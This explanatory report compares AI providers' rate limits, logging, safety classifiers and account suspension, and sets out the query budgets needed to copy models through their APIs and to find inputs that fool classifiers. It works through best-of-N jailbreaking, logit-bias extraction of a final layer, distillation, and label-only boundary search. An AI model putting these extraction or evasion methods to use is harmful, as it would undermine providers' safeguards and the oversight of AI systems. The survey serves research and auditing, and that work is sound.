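# Query limits and API monitoring: defence against attacks, obstacle to outside audits

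## How access to a model is limited and monitored

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable AI models on their own computers and sell access over the internet. A customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) and gets back an answer. Each request and its answer count as one query. The companies limit how many queries an account may send in a given period, keep records of them, and suspend accounts whose traffic looks abusive. They do this partly to stop people from copying a model or searching for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Outside researchers who want to check how a model behaves mostly have to use the same interface, under the same limits.

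Suppose two accounts each send 30,000 similar prompts to one model. The first belongs to a rival developer who will train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The second belongs to an outside auditor who is measuring how often the model gives dangerous advice when a user rewords the question slightly. Both generate their prompts from templates and send them by script. They differ mostly in what they do with the answers afterwards, which the provider cannot observe.

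### The path of a request

Attackers and outside auditors both begin by opening an account, normally in the name of an organisation. For some models, OpenAI also verifies who is requesting access. According to its *API Organization Verification*, the checks can cover business records, a physical government-issued ID and a selfie, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. The account holder then creates an API key, a secret string that the software attaches to each request so that the provider knows whose limits apply and whom to bill.

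When a request arrives, the provider compares the account's recent traffic with its rate limit, the cap on requests or text per period. An account over its limit gets an error instead of an answer. A request within the limit must still pass safety classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect when a user asks for a safeguarded task or when the main model produces harmful output. They can block a request before the model has written anything, or cut an answer off halfway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists what the classifiers on its newer models look for: help with cyberattacks, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning, and other breaches of policy. The categories for competing models and reasoning apply directly to the distiller in the example, though Anthropic concedes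 that benign machine learning work can also trigger the first. OpenAI sometimes delays an answer while it runs a further check. A notice of this delay does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

Customers can have Anthropic's API retry a declined request on another model, so the model that answers may not be the one they asked for. The response names the model that produced the text, and later requests in that conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Most customers will find this convenient, but it changes which model is being tested partway through a measurement of failure rates. The testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, therefore records which model produced each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* also warns that a refusal typically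 scores zero on a test, so it looks the same as a failure at the task.

Finally, the provider normally stores the prompt and the answer, often with the classifiers' results, in a query log.

Four controls act along this path. A rate limit caps the number of requests and the amount of text, regardless of content. The provider also charges for every query, whoever sends it. It logs the content of queries so that it can compare those sent hours or days apart. Abuse detection uses software or human reviewers to check all this for signs of forbidden use. It is the only control that leads to a judgement about the customer, and the most severe penalty is suspension.

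### What rate limits ration

Anthropic enforces its limits with a method called a token bucket. The bucket holds up to *B* requests and refills at a steady rate *r*. Each request takes one out, and a request made when the bucket is empty returns an error. An account can therefore send at most *B* + *rt* requests over a period *t*. The bucket can be very small, as Anthropic's *Rate limits* notes that the company might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second. Separate limits apply to tokens, the words and word fragments in which language models read and write.

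The standard limits that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late November 2026 depend on the customer's tier. The figures below are for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which share one limit, and for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models. The OpenAI figures come from the company's *Rate limits*.

| Provider and tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
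| Anthropic, Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
| Anthropic, Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 in, 300,000 out |
| Anthropic, Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out |
| OpenAI, Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| OpenAI, Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40,000,000 |

These limits are high relative to the 30,000 queries in the example. If each prompt is 200 tokens long and each answer 300, the job would use 6 million input tokens and 9 million output tokens. On Anthropic's Start tier it would take about an hour and a half because of the output limit; the request limit alone would allow it in under eight minutes, and the input limit in twelve. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier it would take about a quarter of an hour. All 30,000 prompts could also be sent to Anthropic as one batch for later processing, since a batch may hold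 100,000. The spending cap is tighter, as $500 allows about 1.7 cents per query. New organisations may face lower limits, because Anthropic can place them in an Evaluation tier until they build up a history, which it describes as part of preventing fraud and abuse.

Many of these controls have little to do with security. OpenAI says its limits protect against misuse, keep access fair among customers, and control the load on its servers. Its example of misuse is somebody flooding the API to disrupt the service, and it does not mention copying a model. Anthropic also cites misuse and capacity.

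The details of the rules also suggest that the limits are meant to share out computing power rather than to prevent attacks. OpenAI moves a customer up a tier automatically once its total purchases reach a threshold, $500 for the highest, without asking what the customer is doing. It can also return an error to an account well within its limits if traffic grows too fast. As a rule of thumb, an account that has reached a million input tokens per minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. By default, Anthropic's input limit excludes text that its servers have recently processed and cached, so if four-fifths of the input is cached, a limit of 2 million tokens per minute lets through 10 million. This makes sense for sharing out computing power, since cached text takes less work to process, but it would be an odd defence, because thousands of prompts built on one long template gain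 the most from caching.

### Price, logs and suspension

A rate limit applies per organisation, so a person with ten organisations has ten allowances. That person still pays about the same price for every query, whichever account sends it. Anthropic has begun to use price as a safeguard. It charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output, which it says is meant to disrupt attempts to circumvent its safeguards at scale. The charge covers biological harm, competing models and reasoning extraction, the categories in which Anthropic measured few false positives as of September 2026. Refused requests in the cyber category remain free. All refusals, charged or not, count against the rate limit. Prices do not depend on the purpose of a query, and they burden a doctoral student more than a well-funded person trying to copy the model.

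Neither of these controls shows what an account is trying to do, so the provider also needs logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives longer periods for traffic that its classifiers flag as a violation: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classifier scores. These longer periods will probably apply to an auditor whose prompts resemble attacks.

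Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps none of their data. Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, when it began requiring 30 days of storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Detection that judges a query together with earlier ones is called stateful. The example is awkward for auditors because the auditor with 30,000 reworded questions is doing nearly the same thing, except that the auditor has to continue after the first success and count the rest, while an attacker can stop.

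OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction alone. In August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, a system to look for patterns across related interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a signal naming the type of activity. Axios, in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), described this as a growing difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, and quoted Anthropic as expecting its storage rule to be unpopular. The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers a temporary exemption for the Fable models and promises a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's cloud.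 Automated monitoring continues under either company's arrangement, so an auditor who obtained zero retention would gain privacy but could still lose the account.

Providers usually suspend access in steps. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. Companies that build products on the API can label each of their users with an anonymous identifier, which lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the others. OpenAI can also suspend access temporarily when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, and its *Cybersecurity checks* says that legitimate security research may occasionally be flagged.

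The rules behind these penalties do not clearly separate the distiller's account from the auditor's. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate a customer it suspects of a violation. The policy forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without authorisation, which applies to the distiller. It also forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, so the auditor may be in breach too, depending on the prompts. Using several accounts to avoid detection is also forbidden, a tactic that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to three AI laboratories with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Prior permission from Anthropic would lift the bans on training and jailbreaking, but the policy makes no such exception for good intentions.

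### What an answer contains

How much the holder of either account can learn from 30,000 queries depends on what the API returns. Both have black-box access, which means they see inputs and outputs but not the model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity. Because the classifiers stand in front of the model, both users see the combined behaviour of the model and the classifiers.

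Black-box answers vary widely in how much they reveal. A content filter might return only a label, "allowed" or "blocked", which carries at most one bit of information. A score between 0 and 1 to three decimal places has about a thousand possible values and can carry up to ten bits. Some services combine formats; OpenAI's *Safety best practices* mentions that developers can request moderation scores along with generated text. A language model can reveal even more, because at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before picking one. Ordinary text shows only the chosen token, but some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely candidates.

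The saving can be large. Say an auditor wants the probability that a model begins its answer to some question with "Yes", and the true figure is 10%. From text alone the auditor must ask again and again and count. The standard error after *n* queries is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so pinning the figure down to within one percentage point takes about 900 queries. If the API returns token probabilities, one query is enough. (This works for a single word. Whether a long answer is harmful is a question that somebody still has to settle by reading it.)

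Scores also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Someone altering an image bit by bit to fool a classifier can tell from the score whether each change helped, whereas the label stays the same until the classifier is fooled. Someone copying a language model can use its probabilities to train the new model on how the original ranked the words it did not output. A provider that withholds scores therefore raises the query budget, the number of queries a task requires, for both attackers and auditors.

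Anthropic withholds the full text of a model's reasoning, which is especially informative, and returns only a summary. It does, however, disclose the policy area that triggered a refusal. Auditors need this information to tell a blocked request from a failed one, but attackers can use it to work out which classifier to get around.

### Who the auditors are

Academics are probably closest to the example, because they tend to work through ordinary paid accounts, on research budgets, and want results that others can repeat. Journalists also test models, often on a deadline, and may prefer that the provider not recognise them, in case it treats known testers differently from the public. Nonprofits examine models on behalf of people the models affect, or specialise in particular dangers. Government institutes such as UK AISI can write their own testing tools and may negotiate access that the public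 lacks. Contracted evaluators work under an agreement with the provider that usually settles what they may test and publish.

The boundaries between levels of access are not strict, and a provider can give selected outsiders more access than the public has. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to models it had not yet released, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to review the researchers' prompts and the models' answers to enforce the terms, and to withdraw any feature without notice. The researchers had to agree not to distil the models or try to extract OpenAI's technology, so they were not allowed to use this access to test how easily an outsider could copy one of the models.

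## How many queries it takes to copy a model

Copying a model can mean at least three things, which take very different numbers of queries. An attacker may want the parameters themselves, or a model that gives the same answers as the original, mistakes included, for instance to study the original's weaknesses in private. A rival developer usually wants the capability, meaning a model that does the job about as well, even if it words its answers differently and makes different mistakes. Researchers call all three model extraction, and their published query budgets range from a few dozen to several hundred million.

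Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) define these aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. An exact copy has the same architecture and parameters as the original. A functionally equivalent copy returns the same output as the original for every possible input. For copies that fall short of this, they measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agrees with the original, and accuracy, the share on which the copy is right. If the original labels 90 out of 100 pictures correctly, a copy that gives the same 100 labels, mistakes included, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a copy that labels every picture correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

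No number of queries can reveal the exact parameters of most neural networks, because different parameters can produce identical answers. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it changes none of the answers. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change them either. In practice, "recovering the parameters" therefore means recovering them up to changes of this sort.

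### Solving for the parameters

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that might estimate the probability that a borrower will default from *d* numbers about that borrower. It multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds a constant *β*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *β*))

Rearranging this gives the log-odds, which are linear in the unknowns:

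ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *β*

The attacker chose the inputs and can calculate the left-hand side from the probability that the API returned, so each query gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. The attacker can solve for all of them with *d* + 1 queries, as long as the inputs are independent, so that no equation follows from the others. Fewer queries are not enough, because more than one solution would fit the equations.

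Take a model with two inputs. The query (0, 0) returns 0.269, whose log-odds are −1, so *β* = −1. The query (1, 0) returns 0.731, with log-odds of 1, so *w*₁ = 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.119, with log-odds of −2, so *w*₂ = −1. These three queries are enough to recover the whole model, regardless of how many records its owner used to train it.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regressions trained on public datasets by solving equations for their parameters. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also copied models that they had trained in their own accounts on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. A model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, one for each parameter (ten classes with 65 parameters each),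 and cost seven cents. A decision tree on BigML with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries. Because decision trees have no equations to solve, the team used the confidence values to tell which branch of the tree each input had reached.

Small neural networks took more queries to copy. For one with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 94.3% of randomly chosen inputs. Agreement rose to 99.8% with 4,450 queries and 99.99% with 11,125. A survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), reports that such equation-solving usually takes one to four queries per parameter and requires the attacker to know the model's architecture beforehand.

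A copy can also closely match a model's answers when the queries don't determine the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters using only 41,216 equations. Many different parameter settings satisfy so few equations, yet the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only about a thousandth.

All of this relies on the API returning probabilities. If it returns only a label, the attacker learns which side of the boundary *w*·*x* + *β* = 0 an input lies on, but doesn't get an equation to solve. The attacker can still find the boundary by taking two inputs with different labels and querying the midpoint, which shows which half of the line between them the boundary crosses. Repeating this for twenty queries locates the crossing to about a millionth of the original distance. A boundary in *d* dimensions takes *d* such points,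 so a model with 40 inputs needs around 800 queries instead of 41. Even then the attacker can reproduce only the model's decisions, not its probabilities, because multiplying all the weights and *β* by the same positive number changes the probabilities but leaves every label the same.

Tramèr and colleagues found that matching the original on over 99% of inputs took up to 100 times as many queries with labels alone as with scores, for both multiclass regressions and neural networks. Withholding scores raised the price of copying these small models, but only from a few cents to a few dollars at most.

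### Larger networks

Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker can also recover a neural network's weights directly. Their method worked on networks with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease comes from one unit. By comparing the slopes on either side of a crease, the attacker can work out that unit's weights up to sign, and a later step determines the signs. The method required outputs to 64-bit precision.

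The same paper also proves that no such method can copy every network with few queries. A network with a single hidden layer can return zero everywhere except in a tiny region of its input space. If each input is a pixel with 256 possible values, 30 hidden units are enough to make an attacker need about 256¹⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) queries to find that region. Efficient attacks work because trained networks seldom look like this, and the attacker has to assume that the target doesn't either.

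In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe how later researchers, including Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov in 2020, extended direct recovery to deeper networks. They also explain why none of these methods works on a commercial language model. Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. These models also use other kinds of unit and more complicated layers, return numbers of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered so far. At one query per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would take one account more than a year to copy at 13,000 requests per minute, the limit on Anthropic's Scale tier.

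The alternative is to train a copy on the original's answers, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on what the attacker already has. Jagielski and colleagues copied two small image classifiers, giving the attacker all the original training images but none of the labels. For one of them, which sorts photographs into ten classes, ordinary training on 4,000 answers produced a copy with 86.5% accuracy, against 95.8% for the original. A method that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 88.0% with 250 answers and 93.3% with 4,000. The unlabelled images therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of 16, a reduction that an attacker without relevant images would not have had.

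The paper's larger test was less favourable to the attacker. The target was a classifier with 193 million parameters that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, the classifier's top five guesses included the right answer 97.2% of the time. The attacker sent it about 130,000 public images and trained a new model on the answers. The best copy scored 86.2% on the same measure, compared with 85.1% for a model trained in the same way on ImageNet's own free labels. Querying the target therefore gained the attacker about one percentage point over using the free labels, and the copy remained 11 points below the original.

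More queries do not make such a copy identical either. The team trained several copies of a clothing classifier on the same answers, changing only the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. Agreement reached only 93.4% on ordinary test images. It rose to just 93.7% when the copies used the same random choices as the original, because graphics processors add some randomness. Agreement was 67.1% on images altered to fool the classifier and 60.2% on random noise. A copy made by training is thus least reliable on unusual inputs, which matter to both attackers and safety testers.

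### The final layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues obtained exact information about a commercial language model by starting from its final layer. Just before a language model picks its next token, it has condensed the whole prompt into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W**, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to produce a raw score, or logit, for each token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

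The logits therefore cannot vary freely. If *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every set of five logits would lie in one plane, and after two independent answers any further one would be a combination of those two. In general, the logit vectors fill a space of exactly *h* dimensions, so an attacker can find the hidden width by collecting logit vectors for random prompts and counting how many are independent. Rounding keeps later vectors from being exact combinations of earlier ones, so in practice the attacker looks for a sharp drop in how much the vectors vary along successive directions. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions.

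The same calculation recovers **W** itself up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The attacker learns the space that the logits occupy, but not which coordinates the model uses inside it.

No commercial API returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. An attacker could combine the two to bring any token into the top five and read its score relative to a reference token, covering four tokens per query. Recovering the full matrix then takes roughly *h* × *l* / 4 queries, where *h* is the model's width and *l* is the size of the vocabulary. For a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 13 million queries.

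OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed the widths they found. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Finding the width | Recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million queries, $1 | under 20 million queries, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million queries, $2 | under 40 million queries, $12 |
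| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million queries, $200 | estimate: under 400 million queries, $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million queries, $800 | estimate: under 400 million queries, $8,000 |

To protect the weights, the team did not extract the final layer of the GPT-3.5 models, and at OpenAI's request it kept their widths secret. The bills were small despite the large query counts because each query contained only a few tokens. The cost would hardly have deterred this attacker, but the number of requests might have. Even so, 20 million queries would take less than a day at 15,000 requests per minute, OpenAI's highest standard limit today.

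The method did not recover most of the model. In the smallest LLaMA, the final layer holds about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or under 2%. The layers beneath it contain non-linear steps, and even one such step makes the argument about dimensions fail. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though its width gives some indication of the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. They left open whether attacks of this kind are more dangerous than plain distillation.

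Carlini and colleagues also showed that **W** can in principle be recovered slightly more precisely, though they had no efficient algorithm for doing so. The last step before the final layer normally rescales the hidden numbers so that they lie on a sphere, which puts the logits on an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. Fitting that ellipsoid removes about half of the remaining uncertainty and determines **W** up to a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis one layer down. If a narrow layer sits beneath the final one, the logits lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and measuring that surface reveals the narrow layer.

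### How providers changed their APIs

The team notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to its web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

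The attack is still possible under the restriction, but it takes more queries. An attacker who can set a bias but can't see probabilities can find a token's logit by raising the bias until the model picks that token. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times the quarter of a query needed before. Removing the bias option would have been safer, but customers use it to keep a model's output within a required format, and researchers have built experiments that rely on it.

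A provider can also add noise to the scores it returns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose this for accounts suspected of copying. Scores help in training a copy because they show which other answers the model rated as likely. If the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can send the same input *M* times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by *M*. The paper proves that no other estimate does better in the worst case. Reducing the variance to a twenty-fifth therefore takes 25 queries per input, which would turn the distiller's 30,000 prompts into 750,000 queries. If the provider instead derives the noise from the input, repeating a query returns the same scores, so averaging doesn't reduce the noise.

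However, the noise has a downside for innocent users. Beyond mild settings, it changes some of the answers as well as the scores, and the scheme relies on the answers still looking plausible. An auditor whom the provider flagged by mistake would measure the noise along with the model.

### Copying through text alone

Many providers now return no scores for their newest models, so a distiller must work from text. The distiller sends prompts to the original model, or teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to produce similar answers. This method does not solve a system of equations, so the distiller cannot calculate the number of queries from the number of unknowns. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody has established a lower bound on the number of queries needed for extraction, because a student trained on many different inputs can generalise from one to another.

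The evidence is therefore experimental. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared six extraction methods and ten defences under matched conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* Their attack tests used Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion as the student. They tested four of the methods at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The simplest, SeqKD, trains the student directly on the teacher's answers. SODA adds a second step that trains the student to prefer those answers to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each response, and QEDKS generates follow-up questions from the teacher's earlier responses.

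The next table shows average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, followed by a fidelity score that measures how similar the student's open-ended answers are to the teacher's. Higher fidelity scores mean more similar answers, and they can be negative.

| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 0.343 | 61.1%, 0.337 | 60.5%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 0.344 | 61.1%, 0.338 | 61.4%, 0.159 |
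| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 0.337 | 61.1%, 0.073 | 56.3%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 0.350 | 59.1%, 0.349 | 57.7%, 0.350 |

The scores for 100 queries, in the left-hand column, are about as good as those for 10,000 and sometimes better, but they most likely show what the student could do before training rather than how well 100 queries copy a model. The student was already a capable assistant from the same family as the teacher, and Liu and colleagues give no score for it before training. With their settings, 100 answers allow SeqKD only three or four updates to the student's weights. After so little training, all four students had nearly the same fidelity score and repeated themselves equally often.

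The decline at 10,000 queries is also hard to attribute to the queries themselves. The team did not adjust the training settings to the budget, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD student's answers rose from 12% to 46%. That repetition alone would make the answers less like the teacher's. Someone seriously trying to copy a model would notice it and change the settings. The benchmark shows that collecting more answers does not guarantee a better copy, but it does not establish how many a good copy needs. By comparison, Anthropic said the distillation campaigns it detected involved more than 16 million exchanges, 1,600 times the largest budget in the benchmark.

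The results support the distinction between capability and fidelity. At 1,000 queries, the Model Leeching student was about as accurate as the SeqKD student, but its answers resembled the teacher's far less. It was trained on bare answers, which did not teach it to imitate the teacher's way of writing. A provider that looks for copies by comparing styles could miss such a student.

None of the ten defences worked against every attack. Three alter the teacher's answers to make them less useful for training. The strongest effect was on QEDKS, where one of these defences lowered the student's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%. The same defence lowered the SeqKD student's accuracy by less than a point and slightly raised the SODA student's. (These tests used a different pair of models, from Alibaba's Qwen family.) Three others hide a statistical signal in the answers, which a student is supposed to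 pick up so that the provider can recognise the student later. Often the signal was no stronger in students trained on marked answers than in students trained on clean ones. Three more inspect incoming queries, but they mostly missed attacks that used natural-looking prompts.

The tenth defence compares a suspect model's answers with the teacher's on a set of probe questions. It tended to rate three real copies as less related to the teacher than four models that had never seen the teacher's answers, so it would have implicated the wrong developers.

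Attackers can also try to remove a hidden signal by rewriting the answers before training, but this makes the copy worse. For one of the signals, translating the answers into French and back brought the detector's reading closer to that of a clean student, but also reduced the student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

Text outputs can therefore transfer skill at the kinds of task the prompts cover, as far as the student is able to learn it. They can also transfer the teacher's style, if the distiller wants it. They do not reveal the teacher's parameters, and they show only the words it produced, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Where a provider withholds the model's full reasoning, as Anthropic does, the student has to learn from conclusions and summaries. The experiment with the clothing classifier suggests that the student's behaviour on inputs the distiller did not send is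 largely left to chance.

### Text that the model has memorised

Answers can also contain passages that the model memorised from its training data, such as somebody's emails or a page of a copyrighted book. Researchers also use the word "extraction" for attacks that retrieve these passages, but these attackers want the data and may have no interest in the model.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, April 2026) measures the risk of extraction by the number of queries an attacker needs. An API meets the paper's standard at level *b* if any attacker would need at least 2^*b* queries, on average, to make the model produce any protected passage of a given length. Raising *b* by one doubles this minimum.

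The estimate of *b* depends on how highly the model ranks each correct token of the passage, given the text before it. An attacker who can restrict the model to its *r* most likely tokens has at best a one in *r* chance of getting the token ranked *r*th. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of getting the whole passage. If every token ranks first, a single query is enough and *b* is zero. If each of ten tokens ranks second, the chance is one in 2¹⁰, so the attacker needs about a thousand queries and *b* is 10.

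This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes an attacker who already knows the passage and can choose the best setting for every token. No real attacker could do this, so a real attack would normally need a larger budget. The assumption is meant to give the provider a figure that does not depend on the skill of the attacks tried so far.

The study tested open models under simulated API limits. Within 2³² queries (about 4 billion), 20% of the passages examined from a collection of books could be extracted from the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid reciting text reduced this share to 0.4%, and also limiting what the API exposes lowered it to 0.03%. Extracting passages from larger models generally took fewer queries.

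Some passages that were not in the training data also took few queries to extract, because they were predictable. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's reproduction of a text as proof that the model was trained on it.

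## How many queries it takes to find inputs that fool a model

An attacker can get a banned picture past a content filter without a copy of the filter, using just one altered version that the filter allows and that people can still recognise. An adversarial example is an input that fools a model after a small change. A decision-based attack searches for one using only the model's final decision on each query, such as "allowed" or "blocked". The attacker only has to explore how the model behaves around a single input, so the number of queries needed to copy a model is a poor guide to the number needed to fool it.

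Attackers need far fewer queries when they can see a model's scores or parameters, not just the label it chooses. Scores show whether each change to an image brings the model closer to a mistake, and an attacker with the parameters can calculate which changes would shift the decision fastest. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) compared attacks with different kinds of access on ResNet-50, an image classifier. One attack that used the parameters took about 44 passes through the network per image, while the paper's own Boundary Attack, which uses only the label, took about 1.2 million queries.

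An attacker can also alter the picture using other models and send only the finished result. This takes hardly any queries, but it often fails. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier test in which only 18% of such pictures made a commercial classifier return the attacker's chosen label.

### Finding the boundary

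Suppose a filter checks two numbers for each input, *x* and *y*, and allows the input only if 3*x* + 4*y* is at least 5. The line 3*x* + 4*y* = 5 is the boundary between allowed and blocked inputs. The attacker doesn't know this rule. The filter blocks the attacker's original input, (0, 0), but allows a harmless input at (4, 0).

The attacker looks for where the decision changes between these two points by repeatedly querying the midpoint, as someone copying a model from its labels would. The filter allows (2, 0), blocks (1, 0) and (1.5, 0), allows (1.75, 0) and blocks (1.625, 0). These five queries narrow the interval from a length of 4 to 0.125.

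The attacker now has an allowed input at (1.75, 0), but the one nearest the original is at (0.6, 0.8), only 1 away, in a direction the attacker hasn't tried. The attacker can look for a better direction by testing small steps from (1.75, 0). The filter allows (1.85, 0) and (1.75, 0.1) but blocks (1.65, 0) and (1.75, −0.1), so the allowed region lies to the right and upwards. Searching along that diagonal from the original, the attacker finds the boundary near (0.71, 0.71), at a distance of 1.01.

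Halving takes few queries even when the attacker wants great precision. An interval of length 1 shrinks to 2^−*n* after *n* queries, so locating the boundary to within *η* takes about log₂(1/*η*) queries, or ten for a precision of one thousandth. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses a finer precision for inputs with more dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, for which the paper's formula gives a precision of about one part in 58 million. Reaching that precision still takes only 26 queries.

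Finding a good direction is much more expensive. In the example there were two axes to test, while the image has 150,528, and each answer reveals only whether one small step ends on the allowed side. Suppose the attacker tests *q* random directions at right angles to one another in a space of *d* dimensions. The attacker then adds them up, reversing those that led to a block. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give the average squared cosine of the angle between this estimate and the best direction:

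(1/*d*) × (1 + (2/π)(*q* − 1))

A value of 1 means a perfect estimate, and 0 means an estimate at right angles to the best direction. In two dimensions, two queries give 0.82. For the image, 100 queries give about 0.0004, or an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Getting within 60 degrees would take about 59,000 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate after each move because the boundary curves. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that HopSkipJump used 93% of its queries on ImageNet to test directions and 7% to measure distances.

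These attacks work because knowing roughly which direction to change an image in is often enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker who knows whether to raise or lower the most influential 20–30% of pixel values can fool a classifier on more than 70% of images. The attacker can also search fewer dimensions by trying only smooth patterns instead of changing each pixel separately. When Xu and colleagues reduced the search to 9,408 dimensions this way, the change to the image that the attack still needed after 10,000 queries fell by more than half on one of their classifiers.

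### Published query counts

A query count means little without the size of the change to the image, because almost any attack succeeds quickly if it may alter the image beyond recognition. It is also much easier to make the model return any wrong label than one the attacker has chosen. The table gives the size of each change as a percentage of the full range of a pixel value. A "typical" change is the root-mean-square change over the whole image, converted from the distances in the papers. "At most" means no pixel value changes by more than the stated amount.

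All the figures are for ImageNet images, but the classifiers differ. The RayS figure comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, the PARS-OPT figure from Xu and colleagues, and the last row from *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026). "Half" appears where a paper gives the median size of the change, because half the images need a change of that size or less.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Wrong label | Size of change | Queries | Images fooled |
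|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | label | any | typical 0.03% | 1,200,000 | about half |
| Ilyas, 2018 | all scores | chosen | at most 5% | 11,550 | 99.2% |
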